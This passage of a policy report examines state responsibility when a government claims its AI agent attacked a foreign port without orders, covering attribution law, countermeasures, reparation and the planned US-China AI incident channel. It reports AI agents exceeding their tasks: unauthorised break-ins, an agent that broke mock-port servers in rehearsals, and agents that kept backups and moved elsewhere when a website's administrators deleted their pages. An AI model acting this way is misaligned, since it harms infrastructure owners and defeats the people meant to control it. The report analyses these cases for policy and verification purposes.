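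The official would not make the contractor's attack the state's own act simply by admitting to it. Under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for someone else's conduct if it acknowledges and adopts that conduct as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the International Court of Justice held that the occupation had become an act of Iran. An official who reports an intrusion, condemns it and stops it has done nothing similar. A government that kept using the agent's access to the port would be much closer to adoption.

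### An agent run by a private company

If a company ran the agent for its own purposes, without state direction, the attack is not an act of the state. The Medicare break-in appears to be such a case. The port could try to sue the company, but Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, points to remaining gaps in legal liability, especially for the developers of AI models.

The company's home state may still be responsible for its own failure to act. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop harm to other states from its territory, and its best-known source is the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Albania denied laying the mines, and nobody proved who had. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it had failed to warn the ships. The court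 concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, since Albania had kept a close watch on the strait.

A government could fail in the same way with an AI agent. If a company told its government on Monday that an agent was loose in a foreign port's network, and the government warned nobody before the cranes stopped on Thursday, its failure would closely resemble Albania's. The case against the government would be much weaker if the company had told nobody, because the court said that a state's control over its territory does not by itself show that it knew, or should have known, about everything that happened there.

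The UN's norms for state behavior in cyberspace include a similar expectation. A group of government experts proposed eleven voluntary norms in 2015, and the General Assembly called on states to follow them. One is that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts. A later group explained in 2021 that a state that learns of such acts should take reasonable steps within its capacity, but need not monitor everything on its networks. Another norm is that states should respond to appropriate requests for help when an attack hits another state's critical infrastructure.

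Chatham House lists due diligence among the areas of international law relevant to cyber proxies, but governments disagree about whether it is also a binding duty in cyberspace. France, Germany and Japan have described it as an obligation, while the United States, Britain and Israel have said they do not see enough state practice to establish one. A claimant from the second group could accept that it should have warned the port and still deny breaking the law.

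### Three levels of attribution

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, October 2026) proposes dividing the question of responsibility into three separate findings. Technical attribution establishes which state's system acted, using several independent forensic clues. Operational attribution identifies the unit or commander that set up and activated the system, using a record of the authorization. Command attribution requires that the commander knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent its unlawful use.

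In the port example, the official concedes technical attribution in the first sentence of the call. Operational attribution depends on whether the claimant hands over the authorization record. For the officer who gave the agent a vague order, that record may be a signed, harmless-looking request for shipping data. The dispute would then be about command attribution, where the rehearsals on the mock port matter most.

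Malik and colleagues take the command test from the statute of the International Criminal Court, and they warn that an older ruling supports the opposite conclusion. In the Blaškić case, the appeals judges at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that knowing of a risk, "however low", was not enough to make a commander liable. An officer who knew only that agents sometimes misbehave might escape liability under that ruling, but one who had repeatedly watched this agent break this kind of server knew much more about the risk. However, the test comes from the law on international crimes, and stopping a port's cranes in peacetime would not normally be such a crime.

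The proposal is more useful as a list of questions for the claimant than as a test of state responsibility. Malik and colleagues find strong technical evidence for Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, but no operational attribution, because no authorization record is public. Article 4 doesn't require such a record, only proof that some organ of the state ran the system. If governments insisted on all three findings, a claimant could avoid responsibility by keeping the authorization record secret.

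Malik and colleagues would also require governments to notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorizing such a system. They examined bodies in six democracies and found that at most one, the US congressional intelligence committees, could lawfully receive these notices today. A government would struggle to fabricate a notice after an attack, but a rival government would have to persuade the committee to disclose it.

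### Where intent still matters

The Commission's articles contain no general requirement of intent, so whether intent matters depends on the rule the state is accused of breaking. One of the UN norms, for example, concerns activity that "intentionally damages" critical infrastructure, so a state making the claim sincerely could say that it had respected that norm.

The law is less clear on the ordinary duty to respect another state's sovereignty. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026) describes almost the same situation as the port: a state's defensive AI mounts an operation in another country without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. This raises the question of whether the duty has any mental element at all. Governments also disagree about whether sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace. Kurosaki's *The AI Sovereignty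 Paradox* (2026) explains that such a rule protects a state from foreign intrusions but also limits its own operations abroad. A claimant that rejects the rule could admit everything about the agent and still deny a breach.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan 2026) examines whether accidents, such as a drone misidentifying its target and killing a civilian, can violate the UN Charter's ban on force. Whether an act counts as force depends on its effects. Physical harm to people or property clearly can qualify, and a growing number of states would include a cyber operation that does comparable damage to computer systems. It is disputed whether leaving cranes idle is enough, but a crane that dropped a container on a dockworker would cause physical harm, which clearly can qualify.

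According to the International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026), international law increasingly relies on effects, causation and foreseeability. The harm must be one that would not have happened without the state's conduct, and the link between the two must be direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. The rehearsals would count against the claimant on this approach too, because an officer who had seen the agent break a mock port could not call the real damage unforeseeable, even if the officer had not wanted it.

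Intent probably matters more to whether the port's government may use force in reply. Self-defense requires an armed attack, which the International Court of Justice limits to the gravest uses of force. In the Oil Platforms case in 2003, the court noted that the United States had not shown that a mine was laid with the specific intention of harming the ship that struck it, or other American vessels. Lawyers dispute whether this made intent a general requirement. Stopping a port's cranes would be unlikely to count as an armed attack, whatever the intent. In a deadlier case, the no-orders claim would also bear on whether force was necessary, since a government that can confirm that the agent has stopped has less to defend against.

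Short of force, the port's government could take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a state may use to press another to meet its obligations. It might suspend a trade commitment or disable a server that the agent uses. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and the gravity of the wrongful act, so a deliberate attack justifies stronger ones than an accident that did the same damage. Unless the matter is urgent, the port's government must first announce its plans and offer to negotiate.

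A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. If a military unit ran the agent, the port's government may respond excessively if it wrongly concludes that the attack was deliberate. If the agent belonged to a private company and the home state had done nothing wrong, the response is unlawful. Expelling diplomats avoids this risk, because a state may expel them without proving anything.

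### What the port's government may demand

Once there is a wrongful act, the port's government has rights whether or not it believes the official. Article 30 requires the claimant to stop the act if it is continuing, which for an agent includes shutting down any copies. The claimant must also offer assurances and guarantees of non-repetition "if circumstances so require", and they would seem to require it when the operator cannot explain why its agent acted as it did.

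Article 31 requires full reparation for the injury. The claimant would have to restore what it can, for instance by returning stolen files and deleting its copies, and pay for repairs and other losses the attack caused. It might also owe satisfaction, such as an acknowledgment or an apology. The Commission's examples of satisfaction include an inquiry into the causes of an accident and disciplinary action against those responsible, so several of China's demands in 1999 had a basis in ordinary legal practice. Satisfaction must not be out of proportion to the injury or humiliate the responsible state.

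None of the articles gives the port's government a right to read the transcript or inspect the hacking unit. They also did not oblige India to accept the joint investigation that Pakistan demanded in 2022. Rivals have occasionally agreed to such investigations anyway. In 1904 Russian warships fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Admirals from five countries investigated and found that no torpedo boats had been there, and Russia paid compensation.

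A court would not necessarily penalize the state making the claim for keeping its orders secret. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain cited naval secrecy when it refused to produce orders for its own ships, and the International Court of Justice relied on what the ships had actually done. The court allowed a victim that could not get direct proof from another state's territory to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. But it ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the strait for mines to use as evidence. A government that hacked its rival to steal the agent's transcript would have a similarly weak legal defense.

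If a private company ran the agent, the port's government can demand much less. It can ask the company's home state to stop the activity and help with the investigation, but the home state owes reparation only if it breached a duty of its own.

States often pay without admitting legal liability. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The United States said the crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. It did much the same in 1999 for the people killed and injured in Belgrade.

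The port's government could accept a similar payment without endorsing the official's account of the agent. But a voluntary payment does not legally oblige the claimant to prevent another attack, so the settlement would also need to specify what the claimant must change and how the port's government can check that it has.

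## The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel through which they would tell each other about AI incidents. If either country had to tell the other that its AI agent acted without orders, an official would probably try this channel first. Each government's summit documents devote one sentence to the channel.

### What the two governments agreed

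On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials at a meeting in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks left out US chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

On September 25, the last day of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next day China's State Council, its cabinet, published nearly the same sentences with "AI" in place of "SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House expected the next exchange of views "by November 2026", and the State Council "in November 2026".

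The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", so the two texts describe the same channel. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it. If the governments couldn't agree on a name for the technology, they will probably take longer to agree on what makes an incident serious.

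It is also unclear which officials would run the channel. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two countries held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations. Trade officials can pass on a message, but they do not command hacking units and may not know what those units' AI agents are doing. CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which might be a better route for news about a military AI agent.

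A reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, that the deal mostly reflected the American preference for a narrow warning system. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue and other channels, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

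Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese blogger's commentary, connects the agreement to a near miss that CNN reported on September 18. In the blogger's retelling, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot whose output wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst caught the mistake. Neither government has publicly linked the episode to the channel. If the boarding had gone ahead, Washington would have had to explain an order that officers gave because of a machine's error, much as it did after the bombing in Belgrade.

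### What Bessent added and what remains unpublished

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also described the channel as a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government that sends such a notice admits that the agent was its own.

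EconoTimes pointed out that neither government has published who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. A government that receives a warning about its port may therefore have no duty to reply, share what its engineers have found, or wait for a second message before retaliating.

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, wants the US and Chinese governments to settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens to a government that doesn't. Penalties for not reporting would go well beyond anything Washington has described. The account's article, republished by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, quotes a person involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time was short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. Lonergan (2026),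 in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the channel has no means of enforcement or verification. She compares it to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that rivals took to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. A state could use such a channel to claim that an AI agent acted without orders, but the channel would not help anyone check the claim.

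People often suggest the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a template. The United States and the Soviet Union created them under a 1987 agreement, and the American and Russian centers exchange short, formatted notices around the clock. Al-Sayed (2026) objects in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that a government sending a nuclear notice is describing its own actions, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI models. Some of the 2026 break-ins became known only because companies reported them. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese health portal in June instead of an Australian one, Washington might have had nothing to send for months. The nuclear arrangement fits better when a military unit runs the agent, as long as the unit tells the people who staff the channel.

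### The November exchange

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the AI dialogue, so it may have counted as the exchange. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for the two countries to address AI security risks, while Trump opposed global rules. But on November 24, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for November.

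As of early December, no public report mentions a separate round of talks, or any staff, threshold or procedure for the channel. Officials may have met in private. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Bessent announced only one AI result from Shenzhen, and it was about military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

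If an American military agent stopped the cranes at a Chinese port by itself, an official who said nobody had ordered it could be admitting that the United States had broken this understanding. Beijing could then accept the explanation and still have a grievance. The official might answer that stopping cranes isn't a major operation, or that a human was involved because an officer had launched the agent. Tianjiao Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together so that they can't use the term for different amounts of autonomy, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

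### A proposal that leaves out blame

Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* is the most detailed public design for the channel, and it predates the September agreement. They published these provisional recommendations for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy after Trump visited Beijing in May. They argue that existing lines are too slow and lack people who understand AI. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries, for example, requires 48 hours' notice for a call.

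The proposed channel would be voluntary and would carry only technical facts about an incident. Civilian agencies would run it, because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. The State Department could lead for the United States, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. The two sides would also exchange routine messages between emergencies, so that the channel would work when they needed it.

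Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers human life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. A port shutdown might qualify. The Medicare break-in probably would not, but disclosing minor accidents like it could make a later claim more believable.

The channel would handle risks that both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by outsiders. It would exclude attribution, and governments would take clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state to another forum. Excluding attribution makes cooperation easier, because technicians can exchange the addresses an agent used without first agreeing on who was at fault.

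But a state that makes a no-orders claim is disputing that the incident was adversarial. If the claimant decides which incidents qualify, a liar can use the channel by calling an attack a malfunction. If the affected state decides, it may shut out an honest claimant when that claimant's information would be most useful. The word "clearly" helps a little, since at first it would be unclear whether the stopped cranes were the result of an attack, but the affected state might decide within hours.

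The governments could get around this by splitting up the four statements in the original phone call. The technical channel could carry the statements that the agent was the claimant's and that it has stopped, which engineers can at least partly check. Diplomats would deal separately with whether anyone ordered the attack and whether it will happen again. The two sides would have to agree beforehand that receiving a notice does not mean accepting an explanation.

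*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later report by Godek and Elmgren from the same institute, would give the two countries more opportunity to discuss the dispute. It proposes a standing dialogue, with both military and civilian specialists, that would write shared definitions, set notification procedures and hold consultations after an incident.

Jiang goes further and proposes a military hotline through which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. A 2024 Lawfare article describes a similar hypothetical call, in which the American military tells China's that a drone's behavior in the South China Sea is a malfunction and not deliberate. A military line would reach the people who know what the agent was doing, but Elmgren and Koh have a point about its weakness, because Beijing often suspends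 military contacts first in a dispute.

### Criteria first or contact first

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objected that the US and China share no criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no understanding of how to respond. According to EconoTimes, he warned that one side could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack. Such a mistake could have extreme consequences because, as Al-Sayed notes, the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects.

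Reporting criteria would also make silence more informative. If both governments had promised to report any damage to a port within an hour of learning about it, an hour's silence from a government that evidently knew would count against it. Without such a rule, a careful official might wait for permission, so the affected state could learn little from the delay.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Several writers put regular contact ahead of formal rules. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend frequent meetings between technical experts and would postpone discussing red lines until the two sides trust each other more. Elmgren and Koh add that neither country has a mature system for reporting AI incidents at home, and that waiting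 for one could take too long. Yuyuan Tantian's commentary argues for firm rules, but it also supports starting to report early, because nobody can work out how the risks develop without a record of cases.

Regular contact could produce the criteria that LaRoche wants. Officials from both countries could take a public incident, such as the Medicare break-in, separately write the notice they would have sent, and compare the two to see whether they agree on the threshold. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers could supply a first template. It requires companies to report the timeline, the harm, the chain of events and the root cause within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Even two days would be far too long for the first warning to a port, but a fuller report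 later could use the same headings.

Regular contact between technicians may stop in a crisis, though. China did not take American calls after the embassy bombing in 1999 or during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says that no Chinese official wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days or longer. An expert interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) said that China typically prefers private, bilateral messages when it wants to defuse a crisis, so the problem is not a general dislike of direct contact.

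The first notice should therefore be useful even if nobody answers it. A list of addresses to block can help a port whose government is still deciding what to say. The message also has to reach someone who understands it. MacCarthy and Schonander recall that the United States sent technical experts to AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted toward politics and trade.

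### How Beijing has described American agents

Chinese officials have already publicly discussed American agents that exceeded their tasks. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, wrote in its September article about the German programmers' website that OpenAI's agents had posted more than 10,000 messages there. When administrators deleted pages, the agents made backups and told one another where to move, Global Times reported.

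The ministry complained that the companies involved had noticed the abnormal activity within weeks but had not promptly disclosed it, and that similar activity had then appeared elsewhere. It did not suggest that OpenAI or the American government had sent the agents to take over the website. It advised anyone whose agent takes unauthorized actions to stop it immediately and preserve the records. An American official with a real accident to report could follow that advice exactly and point out to Beijing that it came from China's own ministry.

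Accepting the explanation did the ministry no harm in this case, since the story embarrassed an American company. The minister, Chen Yixin, took a different tone the same week in an article about AI risks. Martin reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) that Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking abilities. Chen wrote that some countries and organizations could now carry out complex hacking automatically, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not say that anyone had used either model against China.

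The same ministry has described American AI both as something its makers fail to control and as a potential weapon. After an attack on a Chinese port, officials could use either description, but they would probably think of a weapon first.

Chinese officials would at least understand the claim. A day after Chen's article, the Cyberspace Administration released guidance identifying "loss of control" as a core risk of AI. Elmgren and Koh note that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But Chinese officials also treat control as a duty. In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States have a responsibility to ensure that AI development remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). On that view an accident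 is still a failure, so Beijing might demand an apology, punishment and payment even if it believed the claim. It made the same demands in 1999, when it did not believe the US explanation.

These statements are limited evidence of how Beijing would react, because none concerns an agent run by the American government. They suggest Chinese officials accept that agents can exceed their tasks, but not that those officials would accept this explanation from the Pentagon. The same claim from China would face similar suspicion in Washington. Bessent said in November that people were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks.

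### A constructed exchange about the port

The exchange below is hypothetical, since no two rivals are known to have held one. In it, a military unit ran the agent that stopped the cranes, both governments staff the channel day and night, and the clock starts when the claimant learns what its agent has done. The last column marks the requests a state could reasonably refuse.

| Stage | Request | Value to the affected state | Secrets it costs the claimant | Reasonable to refuse? |
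|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Notice that the agent was the claimant's | High | That the unit runs such agents | No |
| First hour | Shutdown of the agent and all copies | Very high | None | No |
| First hour | Addresses, accounts and files the agent used at the port | Very high | Some equipment used elsewhere | No |
| First day | Other systems the agent could still damage | Very high | Some targets | No |
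| First day | Systems the agent only read | High | Espionage | **Yes** |
| First day | Hash of the preserved logs, lodged abroad | Low now, high later | Almost none | No |
| First weeks | Briefing with the agent's instructions | Moderate | Some methods | No, if unrelated passages stay hidden |
| First weeks | Neutral review of a few agreed questions | High | Some, seen only by the reviewers | No |
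| First weeks | Complete transcript | High | Unused software flaws and tools | **Yes** |
| First weeks | The model itself, for a rerun | Moderate | The weapon | **Yes** |
| Later | An enforced block on the port's network | High | Almost none | No |
| Later | The unit's full target list | Moderate | Its most sensitive plans | **Yes** |
| Later | Compensation | High for the victims, low as evidence | None | No |

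In the first hour, the claimant's notice should give the minute the agent entered, the addresses it used, the minute the claimant cut its access and the time of the next message, and should describe the cause as under investigation. It should not say that nobody ordered the attack, because the claimant cannot know this yet, and the American and Indian governments both damaged their credibility with early explanations they later had to change. The unit may lose some equipment by revealing the addresses, but the port's engineers would probably find most of them in their own logs within days.

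The affected state can acknowledge the notice without promising anything. Its engineers can block the addresses and check the times while its leaders decide what to say. If the agent is still active after the reported shutdown, the affected state will know that the claimant was either lying or mistaken.

On the first day, the hardest request to meet is for a list of every other system the agent entered. Suppose the unit had sent the agent to spy, and it had copied files from the customs service and left a program running at an electricity company. The claimant should name the electricity company immediately, because lives may depend on it. It could reasonably leave out the customs service, since few governments would admit to espionage that did no physical damage. But it should say that the list omits systems the agent only read. If it calls the list complete and the affected state later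 finds the customs intrusion, that state will doubt the rest of its account.

The claimant should also preserve its logs and deposit a hash of them in a neutral country. This would reveal almost nothing secret, so it would be hard to find an innocent reason for refusing. The affected state should preserve its own logs too, because an honest claimant may need them to show that its transcript is genuine.

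The dispute about orders becomes serious in the first weeks. In the briefing, the claimant would show the affected state what the agent had been told to do and explain what it thinks went wrong. An officer who had deliberately given a vague order could easily get through that. A neutral review would be harder to get through if the reviewers asked, for example, whether the unit had seen the agent break similar servers in rehearsals, whether anyone had discussed stopping the port, and whether the software enforced any limits. The reviewers could limit their report to their answers and how far they had been able to check them. The affected state should choose the period they examine.

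The affected state can learn more from a modest request than from a sweeping one, even if the claimant refuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest claimant would accept this narrow review 60 percent of the time and a liar 20 percent. A refusal halves the odds that the attack was an accident, so an affected state that had put the chance at 20 percent would lower it to about 11 percent. If the state instead demanded full access to the hacking unit, an honest claimant might agree 10 percent of the time and a liar 5 percent. A refusal would then lower the chance only from 20 to about 19 percent, because both would usually refuse. Pakistan's demand for a joint inquiry in 2022 had this weakness, since India had military reasons to refuse whether or not it was telling the truth.

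The later requests are mostly about preventing another attack. Once the claimant has put the port on its list of forbidden networks, neutral engineers could watch the claimant's software refuse to connect to it. The test would cover only the software the claimant chose to show, so the port would still have to monitor its own network. But the claimant reveals almost nothing by agreeing, because the affected state already knows it wants its port on the list.

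The claimant could compensate the port before the dispute about orders is settled. It could also deposit a sum with a neutral bank, which would pay the money to the port if another of the claimant's agents entered the port's network within two years. The claimant would expect to get the deposit back if it had fixed the problem, but not if it planned a second attack. The port would still have to prove that any second agent was the claimant's, and the claimant would have less reason to volunteer that information after one expensive admission.
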